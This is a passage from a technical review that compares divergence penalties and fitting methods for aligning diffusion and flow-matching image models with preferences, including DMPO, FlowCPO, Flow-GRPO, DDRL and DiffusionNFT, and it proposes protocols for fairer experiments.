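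Little of this applies to diffusion models. The density ratio of a token from a finite vocabulary behaves differently from that of a denoising step with thousands of coordinates, so we can't infer a good η for one from a good η for the other. The two experiments both apply f′ to individual steps and compare the penalties without matching their strengths. In both, JS does slightly better on most preference scores. They also share an author, Xueqian Wang, so the second is not a fully independent replication of the first.

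### A protocol for a fair test

Someone with a modest budget could run a much better test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Once the preference model exists, an SPO run takes 12 hours on four A100 processors, or 48 GPU-hours. Trying four strengths of each of two penalties, then doing five final runs with each penalty, would take about 860 GPU-hours.

1. Fix the plan first. Write down one main outcome, the smallest gap that would matter and the analysis, before generating any test images. Bhatnagar did this with a time-stamped plan and a single primary test. A gap of two percentage points in human preference might be a sensible minimum, since a smaller one would hardly justify changing the code.
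2. Match the strengths. Sweep β for each penalty on development prompts and compare models at equal distance from the reference. Include reverse KL at half the β of the JS run as a control.
3. Retrain the chosen settings with new seeds. The best run in a sweep owes part of its score to luck, and fresh runs remove that advantage. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) is a good model. It gave seven optimisers the same tuning procedure on four types of diffusion model and retrained every winner with three seeds. No optimiser won everywhere, and a carefully tuned standard choice was hard to beat.
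4. Generate several images for each prompt, with the same prompts and starting noise for every model. Four images on 1,000 prompts would do for the preference scores. Diversity needs 20 or more images per prompt, but far fewer prompts.
5. Use scores from outside the training loop. For SPO, that rules out PickScore as the main outcome. ImageReward and VQAScore are better choices, with PickScore kept as a check that training worked.
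6. Measure diversity with CLIP similarity and the Vendi score, on prompts with a named attribute, such as the colour of an apple or the species of a tree. Leave out single-image entropy.
7. Ask people. Hide which model made each image, randomise the order and draw the images from all the training runs. About 800 independent judgements can detect a 55% win rate, and about 4,900 can detect 52%. For diversity, have raters count the distinct values of the attribute before they choose.
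8. Treat the training run as the unit of analysis. Average each run's scores over prompts, then compare the runs. A bootstrap that resamples only prompts gives intervals for the particular networks, and these will be too narrow for a claim about the penalty.

With five runs per penalty, such a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about twice the standard deviation between runs. If that standard deviation is similar to the scatter in the α-family, the detectable gap is 0.04 on aesthetics, which is small enough to confirm or refute the JS lead of 0.067. On PickScore it is 0.12, several times the lead Sun and colleagues found.

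## Choosing how the model is fitted to its target

Sun and colleagues changed only the penalty in the loss. Two newer methods change how training fits the model to its target. Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization (DMPO) uses reverse KL, and FlowCPO uses forward KL. Each outperformed a form of DPO in its own experiments, so their results seem to support opposite choices.

### The penalty and the fit

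The penalty defines the target, and the fit is the divergence that training reduces between the model and that target. Under a reverse KL penalty, the target is p* = p_ref exp(r/β)/Z. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

E_θ[r] − β KL(p_θ || p_ref) = β log Z − β KL(p_θ || p*)

Since Z does not depend on the model, maximising the left side means minimising KL(p_θ || p*). Reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty is therefore also a reverse KL fit, which is one reason people confuse the two choices.

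DPO has the same target but is fitted to it differently. For a pair with margin M, the model predicts that the winner is better with probability σ(M), while the label gives the winner probability 1. The loss, −log σ(M), is the KL divergence from the label to the prediction, averaged over the label, so it is a forward KL. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, extended the loss to K outputs drawn from the reference model, with labels proportional to exp(r/β). They proved that the gradient of this extended loss approaches that of KL(p* || p_θ) as K grows. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* extends the proof to denoising paths and therefore calls Diffusion-DPO a forward KL method.

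FlowDPO is the counterpart of Diffusion-DPO for flow-matching models, and uses errors in the predicted velocity instead of errors in the predicted noise. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists it as "implicit reverse KL", tracing it back to the penalised objective from which DPO was derived, but calls the link heuristic. Because this label comes from the penalty, it is compatible with a different label for the fit.

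| Method | Penalty | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Reverse KL | Reverse KL to the target |
| Diffusion-DPO and FlowDPO | Reverse KL | Forward KL to the preference labels |
| The f-divergence losses of Sun and colleagues | Any suitable f | Forward KL to the preference labels |
| DMPO | Reverse KL | Reverse KL to smoothed preference labels |
| Training on winners only | None | Forward KL to the winners |
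| FlowCPO | None | Forward KL to the winners and to the losers |

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, generalised the fit to any f-divergence for language models and got their best results with an α-divergence. They write the model first and the target second, so their reverse KL is this table's forward KL.

### DMPO's loss for one pair

DMPO reverses the order of the label and the prediction. The label can no longer give the loser zero probability, because the divergence would then be infinite. DMPO therefore gives the winner probability 1 − α and the loser α, where α is a small smoothing constant that has nothing to do with the α of the α-divergences. The loss is

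L = σ(M) log( σ(M) / (1 − α) ) + σ(−M) log( σ(−M) / α )

It is zero when σ(M) = 1 − α, which happens at the margin

M* = log( (1 − α) / α )

The best margin is about 2.2 for α = 0.1, 4.6 for α = 0.01 and 6.9 for α = 0.001. Ordinary DPO has no best margin, because widening the margin always lowers its loss.

The derivative of the DMPO loss is simple:

dL/dM = σ(M) σ(−M) (M − M*)

DPO can use the same smoothed labels. Its loss is then −(1 − α) log σ(M) − α log σ(−M), which has its minimum at the same M*. The table gives the push towards a wider margin, −dL/dM, for all three losses at α = 0.01.

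| Margin M | DPO | DPO with smoothed labels | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.064 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.871 | 0.692 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 1.149 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.109 | 0.272 |
| 4.6 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | −0.0097 | −0.0011 |

DMPO barely enforces its finite best margin, even though that looks like its main novelty. However far the margin overshoots, the loss cannot rise above 0.01, and at M = 8 the pull back is about a ninth of what smoothed DPO applies. The larger difference is at the top of the table, for pairs that the model gets badly wrong. DPO pushes hardest on these pairs, whereas DMPO hardly pushes on them at all. That could be useful if many of them are mislabeled, and harmful if they are the ones the model could learn most from.

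This neglect of badly ordered pairs also creates a gap in the derivation. Like Diffusion-DPO, DMPO moves the average over denoising steps outside the loss, which Jensen's inequality allows only where the loss is convex. At α = 0.01, the loss is convex only for margins between about −0.4 and 5.6. The paper argues that margins start at zero and that training raises them, but the margin at a single step can easily be negative. If the margin is −8 at half of the steps and 2 at the other half, the loss averaged over steps is 2.4, while the loss at the average margin of −3 is 4.2. The training loss is therefore not an upper bound on the original loss.

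A further difference appears when people disagree. Suppose a share p of them prefer one image of a pair. Smoothed DPO settles where the model's prediction is close to p. For DMPO, setting the average derivative to zero gives

M = (2p − 1) M*

With α = 0.01, DMPO's optimum predicts an 86% preference for an image that 70% of people prefer, and 98% for one that 90% prefer. The fit thus exaggerates majorities, and DMPO and smoothed DPO share an optimum only when the labels for a pair all agree or split evenly. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) notes that the pairwise version of f-PO, which includes DMPO's loss, does not in general keep the original optimum.

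The exaggeration also effectively weakens the penalty. When people are almost evenly split on a pair, the true difference in reward, d, is small and 2p − 1 is about d/2. DMPO's best margin at α = 0.01 is then about 2.3d, compared with d for DPO, so DMPO treats these pairs as though β were 2.3 times smaller. At α = 0.1 the factor is only 1.1.

DMPO's claim to follow the same direction as reinforcement learning holds only under certain conditions. The theorem compares the target with an exaggerated version of the model, proportional to p_θ^β p_ref^(1−β), which equals the model only at β = 1, but the experiments used β of 100 or more. The theorem also assumes many samples from the reference model for each prompt, while the experiments used pairs of images made by other models.

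### What DMPO achieved

The paper first illustrates the two fits with two-dimensional data. A small diffusion model learned a Gaussian centred at (3, 3) with variance 2. The preferred points came from two clusters of variance 1, with 60% around (4.3, 4.3) and 40% around (1.8, 1.8), and the rejected points came from a cluster around (4.5, 0.8). Each trained model then generated 2,000 samples. Diffusion-DPO's samples avoided the rejected region but spread out rather evenly, while DMPO's gathered around the larger preferred cluster.

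The preferred clusters are not the target, so this result doesn't show that DMPO fits the target more accurately. If W is the density of the preferred points and L that of the rejected ones, independent draws from them follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with reward log(W/L). The reverse KL target is then p_ref (W/L)^(1/β). At β = 1, about 98% of it would lie in a cluster centred near (2.6, 10), far from either preferred cluster. A plot of samples against the preferred points can show that the two losses behave differently, but not which one fits the target better. DMPO also undersampled a cluster that held 40% of the preferred points.

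For images, the researchers trained on the same 851,293 Pick-a-Pic pairs as Wallace and colleagues, with 2,048 pairs per update. These are their scores on the HPS v2 prompts, with the first three columns multiplied by 100:

| Base model and training | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untrained | 20.89 | 26.72 | 34.58 | −0.12 |
| Winners only | 21.59 | 27.71 | 35.37 | 0.56 |
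| Diffusion-DPO | 21.33 | 27.06 | 35.29 | 0.13 |
| DMPO | 21.95 | 27.68 | 36.29 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, untrained | 22.71 | 27.30 | 37.75 | 0.67 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 23.14 | 27.77 | 38.90 | 0.96 |
| DMPO | 23.20 | 28.04 | 39.14 | 1.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, untrained | 22.89 | 29.17 | 37.33 | 1.12 |
| DPO | 23.42 | 29.48 | 37.22 | 1.28 |
| DMPO | 23.73 | 29.84 | 37.62 | 1.29 |

DMPO had the highest PickScore on every base model and every set of prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored 0.62 higher than Diffusion-DPO. That lead is far larger than the differences of a few hundredths between penalties in Sun and colleagues' experiment, and larger than plausible variation between training runs. On Stable Diffusion XL, the lead was 0.06, which is less than the standard error of about 0.08 estimated earlier for 400 prompts without pairing.

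The baseline makes the large lead on Stable Diffusion 1.5 less convincing. The Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO and MaPO models were released checkpoints, while the DMPO team trained its own model, the winners-only model and a further baseline called DSPO. The team chose DMPO's best checkpoint and swept α and β using PickScore on two of the three prompt sets in the main results. Nobody did the same for the released models. The released Diffusion-DPO model is also a weak baseline here, since plain training on winners beat it on all five scores for all three prompt sets. Against winners-only training, DMPO's PickScore lead falls to 0.36, and the winners-only model is slightly ahead on HPS v2. A Diffusion-DPO model retrained for *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* scored 21.36 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, while the DMPO paper reports 21.06 for the released model and 21.65 for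 DMPO. Retraining might therefore close about half of the gap, though the two evaluations may differ in detail.

The comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is more informative, because the same team trained both models. DMPO also exaggerates close preferences only slightly with α at 0.1. It still leads on PickScore by 0.13 to 0.31, depending on the prompts, but the paper lists no β for the DPO run and reports only one run of each method. DMPO had the higher PickScore on only 53% of the HPS v2 prompts, so much of its lead there probably comes from a minority of prompts. The aesthetics scores are best left out because they include what looks like a copying error. The DMPO versions of Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5 have the same averages to four decimal places on two sets of prompts (6.1883 on one and 5.8598 on the other).

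A human study compared DMPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original model and four trained baselines. Each model generated one image for each of 100 prompts, and three people judged each pair of images, giving 1,500 judgements in all. People preferred DMPO to every alternative on general preference, visual appeal and match with the prompt. With only 100 pairs per comparison, each win rate is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points, and having three people judge the same pair does little to reduce that. The study did not include the two stronger base models, on which DMPO's leads in automatic scores are smaller. The paper also reports greater diversity, but its tables contain no measure of it.

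### Is it the direction of the KL?

At least three things change together between Diffusion-DPO and DMPO: the labels become smooth, badly ordered pairs lose their influence, and small majorities count for more. Only the smoothing can be separated from the direction of the KL, most obviously by running DPO with smoothed labels. If smoothed DPO matched DMPO, the finite margin would be the likely cause of the difference, but if it stayed near ordinary DPO, the direction would matter. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* reports no such run, although it would take only a one-line code change.

 

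Language models provide the closest thing to a clean test. EXO, the method of Ji and colleagues, is the reverse KL fit that DMPO later adapted to images. They trained a summariser with 2.8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model:

| Labels | DPO (forward KL), win rate (%) | EXO (reverse KL), win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, smoothed for EXO only | 57.0 | 83.0 |
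| Soft labels from a reward model, the same for both | 70.0 | 88.5 |

In the bottom row, both losses have the same finite optimum, so smoothing cannot explain the 18.5-point gap. Soft labels improved DPO by 13 points, which suggests that the labels and the direction both matter. Both methods used the same settings, which were not tuned for each one separately, so tuning may account for part of the gap.

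Ji and colleagues also found that EXO earned more reward than DPO at the same reverse KL from the reference model. That comparison favours EXO by construction, because fitting with reverse KL directly optimises the trade-off between those two quantities. GPT-4's evaluations are better evidence, although they only cover text.

### FlowCPO's two branches

FlowCPO starts from a different target. It treats the winners and the losers as samples from two distributions and fits a branch of the model to each by forward KL:

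KL(winners || positive branch) + λ KL(losers || negative branch)

Both branches come from one network. Let v be the velocity that the trained model predicts for a noisy image, and v_old the prediction of a moving average of its recent weights. With a mixing weight b (the paper writes β, but it is not a penalty strength), the branches predict

positive: v_old + b (v − v_old)

negative: v_old − b (v − v_old)

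The negative branch makes the opposite of whatever change the trained model makes relative to the average. The loss is the squared velocity error of the positive branch on winners, plus λ times that of the negative branch on losers. The defaults are b = 0.5 and λ = 1. Training needs only noised copies of fixed images.

Han, Liao and colleagues prove that this loss, plus a constant, is an upper bound on the sum of the two forward KLs. The proof resembles that of the denoising-loss bound for diffusion models but needs stronger conditions, including uniform limits on how sharply the velocity can change. The constant may be large, so the bound supports the form of the loss but may not give a good estimate of the divergence.

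They contrast the loss with a simplified FlowDPO, which subtracts the loser's error from the winner's:

||v − u_w||² − ||v − u_l||²

where u_w and u_l are the correct velocities for the winner and the loser. A model can lower this without limit by getting ever worse at losers. FlowCPO adds two squared errors, so its loss can't fall below zero. To see the difference, suppose the winner and loser share the same noisy image. The simplified loss is then linear in v and falls forever in the direction u_w − u_l. FlowCPO's loss is b times that linear term plus 2b²||v − v_old||², so its minimum is at

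v = v_old + (u_w − u_l) / (2b)

The quadratic term limits how far the model moves from the moving average, which lags about a hundred updates behind it. When the average has caught up, v equals v_old and the gradient is exactly b times that of the simplified FlowDPO. A lower bound at every moment therefore doesn't stop the model from drifting over a long run. Han, Liao and colleagues say that the bound does not guarantee stability, and training diverged when they set λ to 10.

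The full FlowDPO also has safeguards that the simplified version lacks. It compares errors with those of a frozen reference model and passes the margin through −log σ, so its loss cannot fall below zero either. For models trained on pairs chosen for GenEval and sampled at guidance 3.0, the simplified loss gave a GenEval score of 0.70, the full FlowDPO 0.81 and FlowCPO 0.84, so FlowDPO achieves most of FlowCPO's improvement over the simplified loss.

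### What FlowCPO achieved

All experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with low-rank adapters for up to 2,000 steps. For the in-domain data, a frozen copy of the model made 16 images per prompt, and the images with the highest and lowest automatic scores formed the pair. The researchers trained separate models for GenEval, text rendering and general preference. The baselines were FlowDPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the preferred images. Each result is an average over five training runs.

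| Training on in-domain pairs | GenEval, guidance 3.0 | GenEval, 4.5 | Text, 3.0 | Text, 4.5 | ImageReward, 3.0 | ImageReward, 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Winners only | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| FlowDPO | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| FlowCPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.25 | 1.22 |

The repeated runs make these results more reliable than most in this literature. FlowCPO's GenEval lead is 0.03 at guidance 3.0, about twelve standard errors, but only 0.005 at guidance 4.5, less than two standard errors. FlowCPO has a large advantage in rendering text at every guidance scale. On PickScore, which helped to select the general-preference pairs, FlowCPO leads 22.94 to 22.76 at guidance 3.0 and trails 22.67 to 22.89 at 4.5.

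FlowCPO's advantage is largest without guidance, where it scores 0.76 on GenEval against 0.59 for FlowDPO. One likely reason is that the training images were made with guidance at 4.5. A loss that fits the winners directly teaches the model to produce similar images without guidance, so adding guidance afterwards helps less. Training only on the winners produced a similar gain, from 0.24 to 0.59.

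The picture changes with pairs from other models. Here the researchers used a public set of about 10,000 human-labelled pairs, with images from FLUX.1-Dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and other open models. These are the scores at guidance 3.0:

| Training on pairs from other models | GenEval | Text | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 0.67 | 0.53 | 22.64 | 1.05 |
| FlowDPO | 0.61 | 0.48 | 22.54 | 0.91 |
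| FlowCPO, b = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 22.32 | 1.00 |
| FlowCPO, b = 1 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 22.46 | 1.02 |

FlowCPO keeps its lead on GenEval, but winners-only training does better on both preference scores. The losing images seem to add little when the images come from stronger models, perhaps because copying the winners already improves the model. Winners-only training also did well in the DMPO experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the pairs came from other models too.

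FlowCPO did not make images more varied, despite forward KL's reputation for covering every mode. Its images were less diverse than FlowDPO's in five of six comparisons, as measured by the Vendi score on eight images per prompt. For text at guidance 4.5, for example, FlowCPO scored 1.50 and FlowDPO scored 1.63. Han, Liao and colleagues do not claim that FlowCPO increases diversity.

### Comparing the two directions fairly

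The two papers favour opposite directions of KL, but almost everything else differs as well:

| | DMPO | FlowCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3.5 Medium | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
| Main data | Human choices between other models' images | Best and worst of 16 of the model's own images, by automatic score |
| What the fit compares | Predicted preferences with smoothed labels | Images with the winners and losers |
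| Anchor | Frozen reference model | Moving average of the trained model |

DMPO and FlowCPO also differ in their targets. DMPO's is the exponential target of the KL penalty, apart from the distortions described above. The winners in FlowCPO's in-domain data follow the distribution of the best of 16 reference images. The density ratio of that distribution to the reference is at most 16, and its KL from the reference is at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. FlowCPO's success may be due as much to this mild target as to forward KL. Neither set of experiments includes the other method, so the results don't contradict each other or settle which direction of KL is better.

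A direct test would keep the target fixed and change only how the model is fitted to it. For each prompt, the reference model would generate several images, and a reward model's scores for them would be converted into soft labels. Three models would train on these labels, using forward KL, reverse KL and JS respectively, with the same margins, frozen reference model, β and number of updates. Because the labels are consistent, all three losses have the same optimum, so any lasting difference must come from how training approaches it. Each loss would need a separate learning-rate sweep, because DMPO's gradient is more than twice DPO's at a margin of zero and α = 0.01.

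A smaller version of the experiment could reuse existing preference pairs to compare ordinary DPO, DPO with smoothed labels and DMPO. It should include a run of smoothed DPO with β divided by 2.3, to allow for DMPO's exaggeration of close preferences. Deliberately reversing 10% of the labels would also help to identify the cause of any gain from DMPO. If DMPO gains mainly by ignoring pairs that it cannot order, its lead over smoothed DPO should grow as the labels get worse. Training only adapters requires modest compute. All of the FlowCPO experiments together took about 288 A100 GPU-hours.

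## Choosing a penalty for online reinforcement learning

DMPO and FlowCPO learn from images that exist before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates new images throughout training, a reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Over-optimisation is a greater danger here because the model keeps moving towards whatever scores well, including images that the reward model overrates, whereas an offline method is affected only by reward errors on its fixed images. *HPSv3++* (2026) points out that the reward model stays frozen while the generated images drift away from those it was trained on, so its scores become less reliable as training goes on. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), the typical signs of over-optimisation are scores that keep rising late in training while artefacts appear and colours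 become oversaturated. Most papers on online training call this reward hacking.

Online methods also have to estimate the penalty separately, usually along the paths that the model has just sampled, whereas Diffusion-DPO builds it into the margin between two images.

### Reverse KL along sampled paths

DPOK minimises

−α E[r(c, x₀)] + β Σₜ E[step KL]

with both averages over the trained model's own paths. The first part of its gradient raises the log probability of every denoising step in proportion to the finished image's reward. The second part reduces the squared difference between the two networks' predictions at the noisy images along the path. Fan and colleagues leave out a third part, which arises because early steps affect which noisy images the later steps visit. It would treat the KL of later steps as a negative reward for earlier ones. They found that training worked well without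 it, but the model then gets no credit for steering away from places where the two networks disagree.

They used α = 10 and β = 0.01, a penalty strength of 0.001 per unit of ImageReward. At that strength, as the earlier example showed, the target is practically a single image for each prompt, so any remaining variety is there because training stops long before the optimum.

In 2025 Jie Liu and colleagues introduced Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to flow-matching models. These models normally use a deterministic sampler, for which the path KL is infinite, so Flow-GRPO samples with added noise and adjusts the rest of each step to compensate. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GeMPO*, write down a family of such samplers in which a number η sets the amount of noise. For the usual straight path between image and noise, a short step of length h at noise level t then has a KL of

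((1 + η²)² / 4η²) · ((1 − t)/t) · h ||v_θ − v_ref||²

where v_θ and v_ref are the two predicted velocities. The first factor is 1 at η = 1, 1.56 at η = 0.5 and about 25 at η = 0.1, so two runs with the same β but different sampling noise have different penalties. The second factor is 9 at t = 0.1 and 0.11 at t = 0.9. An exact KL penalty therefore charges 81 times as much for a change late in generation, when the model settles fine detail, as for an equal change early on, when it settles the layout. Many implementations replace all this with the plain squared difference in velocity, which charges the same for both.

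GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group, which again changes the penalty's effective strength. If that deviation is 0.1, a published β of 0.01 corresponds to 0.001 on the reward's own scale. As the images for a prompt become more alike, the deviation falls and the penalty weakens relative to the reward. This happens when over-optimisation is already more likely.

### Training with and without it

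Fan and colleagues tested the penalty on one prompt, "A green colored rabbit", with 50 images from each model. With the penalty, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored high on both ImageReward and aesthetics. Without it, some images had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. A larger run on 104 captions, with a smaller β, raised ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.55 and left aesthetics almost unchanged (5.39 to 5.43). However, there was no matching run without the penalty.

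Preference scores alone can hide the damage. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) collects these results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with PickScore as Flow-GRPO's training reward and DrawBench, a set of about 200 prompts, as the test:

| Model | PickScore | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.34 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL | 23.41 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
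| Flow-GRPO with KL | 23.31 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

Removing the penalty increased the gain in PickScore by a tenth. It also lowered ImageReward by 0.04, a difference too small to mean much with so few prompts. On these scores alone, dropping the penalty looks like the better choice, but the table has no measure of diversity, and all three scores are learned predictors that training can exploit.

Human votes gave different results. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text correctly. It compared its own method, DDRL, with Flow-GRPO and with DanceGRPO, a similar method without a KL penalty. The last column shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against DDRL, minus the percentage it lost.

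| Method | Penalty | Text accuracy | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Votes against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 0.566 | 0.321 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | None | 0.846 | 0.309 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | Reverse KL | 0.845 | 0.313 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | Forward KL | 0.823 | 0.320 | 1.14 | 0 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO rendered text equally well, but DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by a much wider margin than Flow-GRPO did. Both tended to simplify the picture around one large, centred caption. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because DanceGRPO also avoids guidance where possible and starts its images from a fixed random seed.

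The same researchers' video experiments mostly gave the opposite result. They covered eight combinations of model size, reward model and input type, and in six of them DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by a smaller margin than Flow-GRPO did.

### Forward KL towards data

Ye and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to the noisy images on which the reverse KL penalty compares the model with the reference model. As the model is trained to increase reward, it produces noisy images unlike any that the reference learned to denoise. The reference's predictions for these images are unreliable, so a small difference between the two networks' predictions no longer indicates that the image is sound. They support this explanation with a video model trained by Flow-GRPO at β = 0.1, ten times the usual value. Its KL levelled off midway through training, but noise textures still appeared in the later videos.

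The reference sampler defines the divergence, so its predictions can't be wrong about the distance from itself, however strange the input, though they can be a bad guide to what real images look like. A stable KL also doesn't rule out artefacts. If a model moves all its output to something that the reference produces once in a million attempts, the KL is only 13.8. The experiment shows that a moderate KL does not guarantee good pictures, but this could happen even if the KL were estimated perfectly.

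DDRL takes its measurements on data instead. The stated objective is to maximise

−E_θ[exp(−(r − Z)/β)] − KL(p_data || p_θ)

where Z is β times the logarithm of the data's average exp(r/β). Raising an output's probability p(x) by a tiny ε changes the first term by −ε exp(−(r − Z)/β) and the second by +ε p_data(x)/p(x). The two cancel when p(x) = p_data(x) exp((r − Z)/β), which is the familiar exponential target with the data in place of the reference model. The exponential around the reward is what makes this work. With the plain average reward, the optimum would be the forward KL target, which Ye and colleagues call incorrect.

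Their implementation, however, drops the exponential to keep reward scales comparable with the other methods. It adds the ordinary denoising loss on data to a reward term with GRPO advantages. Apart from the normalisation and the missing step weights, this is the plain forward KL objective. When β is small, its target is very different from the exponential one. For the three images in the earlier example, with β = 0.01, the plain objective gives the two lower-scoring images 0.55% of the output, while the exponential target gives them about 10⁻⁴³. The theorem therefore doesn't describe the method that produced the results, though dropping the exponential may have improved that method.

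The data can be real images or images that the reference model generated in advance. Either way, training doesn't need a second network in memory, and the denoising loss can use one random step per image.

In the main human evaluation, fifteen researchers made about 9,600 blind comparisons of videos. DDRL beat the untrained model in all eight settings, by 4.2 to 22.9 percentage points, and beat Flow-GRPO by 4.2 to 13.0 points. The only image experiment is the text-rendering one above, where the data came from the untrained model. DDRL's text accuracy there was about two points lower than its rivals', so some of its better image quality may come from having optimised less. In the video runs, DDRL and Flow-GRPO both used β = 0.01, but their penalties have different scales because DDRL's is an unweighted denoising loss and Flow-GRPO's is a sum of step KLs. Ye and colleagues did not compare the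 methods at equal distance from the reference.

The theory gives no reason to expect forward KL to resist reward errors better than reverse KL, and it did little better in the earlier example of a rare, overrated image. A more likely advantage is that the data term keeps training the network on the task it already does well, with targets that don't depend on how far the model has drifted. Ye and colleagues found that when a model's denoising loss on data had risen by more than 10%, its outputs had usually deteriorated, so a rise in this loss can serve as a warning sign.

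An older result from Fan and colleagues tempers this. In their supervised baseline, they compared two versions of the forward KL penalty. The first used only the pretrained model's images as training targets, while the second penalised the difference between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' predictions on those images. The first hardly improved visual quality even at large strengths, and the second reduced oversaturation but lowered ImageReward. In theory, both should change the model in the same way if the pretrained model predicts the noise added to its own images as well as possible. Guidance may break that condition, because images made with guidance don't follow the distribution that the unguided model has learned. Anyone who generates data for DDRL should therefore check the guidance setting.

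### Limits on each update

Many online methods also keep the model close to a recent version of itself. DPOK can reuse old images by weighting each step by the probability ratio between the new and old models, clipped to a narrow range around 1. GRPO does much the same. Although this resembles a penalty towards the reference model, it protects against a different problem.

The training rule that Passaro and colleagues take from an earlier method called RAM makes the difference visible. For a noised copy of a generated image, the network learns to predict

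v_θ + β(v_ref − v_θ) + (A/α)(u − v_old)

Here u is the correct velocity for that image, A is its advantage, v_old comes from a lagged copy of the model, and α sets the step size. The middle term pulls the model towards the original model throughout training. The last term compares the image with what the model recently predicted, and v_old changes as the model trains. Only the middle term depends on the original model.

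The total change over many updates can therefore be unlimited even when each update is limited. The next table shows the three-image example after several successive updates, each with a penalty (β = 1) measured from the result of the previous update.

| Updates | Reverse KL: A | B | C | Chi-squared: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.150 | 0.390 | 0.460 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.752 |
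| 3 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.939 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

If the reference were the original model, training would end at the first row. Here the model nearly collapses within four updates. It changes less under chi-squared than under reverse KL after one update, but more by the third.

GeMPO belongs to this group. It is the most general treatment of f-divergences for online diffusion training, but it measures them from the previous policy. Ma and colleagues solve for the best density ratio under the chosen f, then use that ratio as a weight in the ordinary flow-matching loss:

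E[ (f′)⁻¹((Q − ν)/λ) · ||v_θ − u||² ]

Q is the expected reward, ν the normalising constant and λ the penalty strength. The choice of f determines the weights. The paper's "forward KL" has f(u) = u log u, which this report calls reverse KL, and gives exponential weights. Chi-squared gives linear weights, cut off at zero.

Suppose five samples have rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. At λ = 1, the exponential rule gives the best sample 64% of the total weight, and the linear rule gives it 40%. But Ma and colleagues write chi-squared as u² − 1, which makes the penalty twice as strong as KL near u = 1. Halving λ to compensate raises the linear rule's share to 53%, so more than half of the difference came from the stronger penalty.

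Ma and colleagues also allow negative weights, which push the model away from poor samples. If a noisy input is equally likely to have come from a good sample with velocity +1 or a bad one with velocity −1, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give a best prediction of 2, which is outside the range between the two velocities. That may help a robot explore, but an image model that overshoots in this way could produce implausible pictures. Also, if the average weight falls below zero, the loss has no minimum. They truncate the negative weights to keep training stable. They tested GeMPO on bandit problems, simulated robots and DNA sequences, but not on images.

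DiffusionNFT has been more influential for images. Zheng, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, train on noised copies of the model's own finished images and contrast good generations with bad ones. The method needs no path probabilities, so it works with any sampler and stores only the clean images. It uses the two mirrored branches described for FlowCPO. If each image has a reward r between 0 and 1, weighting the positive branch by r and the negative branch by 1 − r gives a best prediction of

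v_old + (2/b) Cov(r, u)

where the covariance runs over the images that could lie behind the noisy input. (This assumes that v_old already predicts the average u correctly.) The model changes only where reward and velocity vary together, and it keeps changing while they do. The pull is towards a recent copy of the model, as in the last term of the RAM rule.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* tests adding an adaptive KL penalty towards the initial model to DiffusionNFT, which already limits its updates. DiffusionNFT had reached a PickScore of 23.61 and an ImageReward of 1.46 on DrawBench, above both versions of Flow-GRPO, although it trained on several rewards rather than PickScore alone. With the penalty, the reward stayed high and fewer images had blank white backgrounds. This is fairly direct evidence that anchoring such a method to the initial model matters,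 though it rests more on examples than on measurements.

### The same target by another route

Two other methods keep an exponential target but train the model towards it differently. The first, by Ou and colleagues, minimises the variance of the log ratio between the target and the trained model. Its gradient on fresh samples equals that of reverse KL, so any difference in results should come from how the method estimates that gradient.

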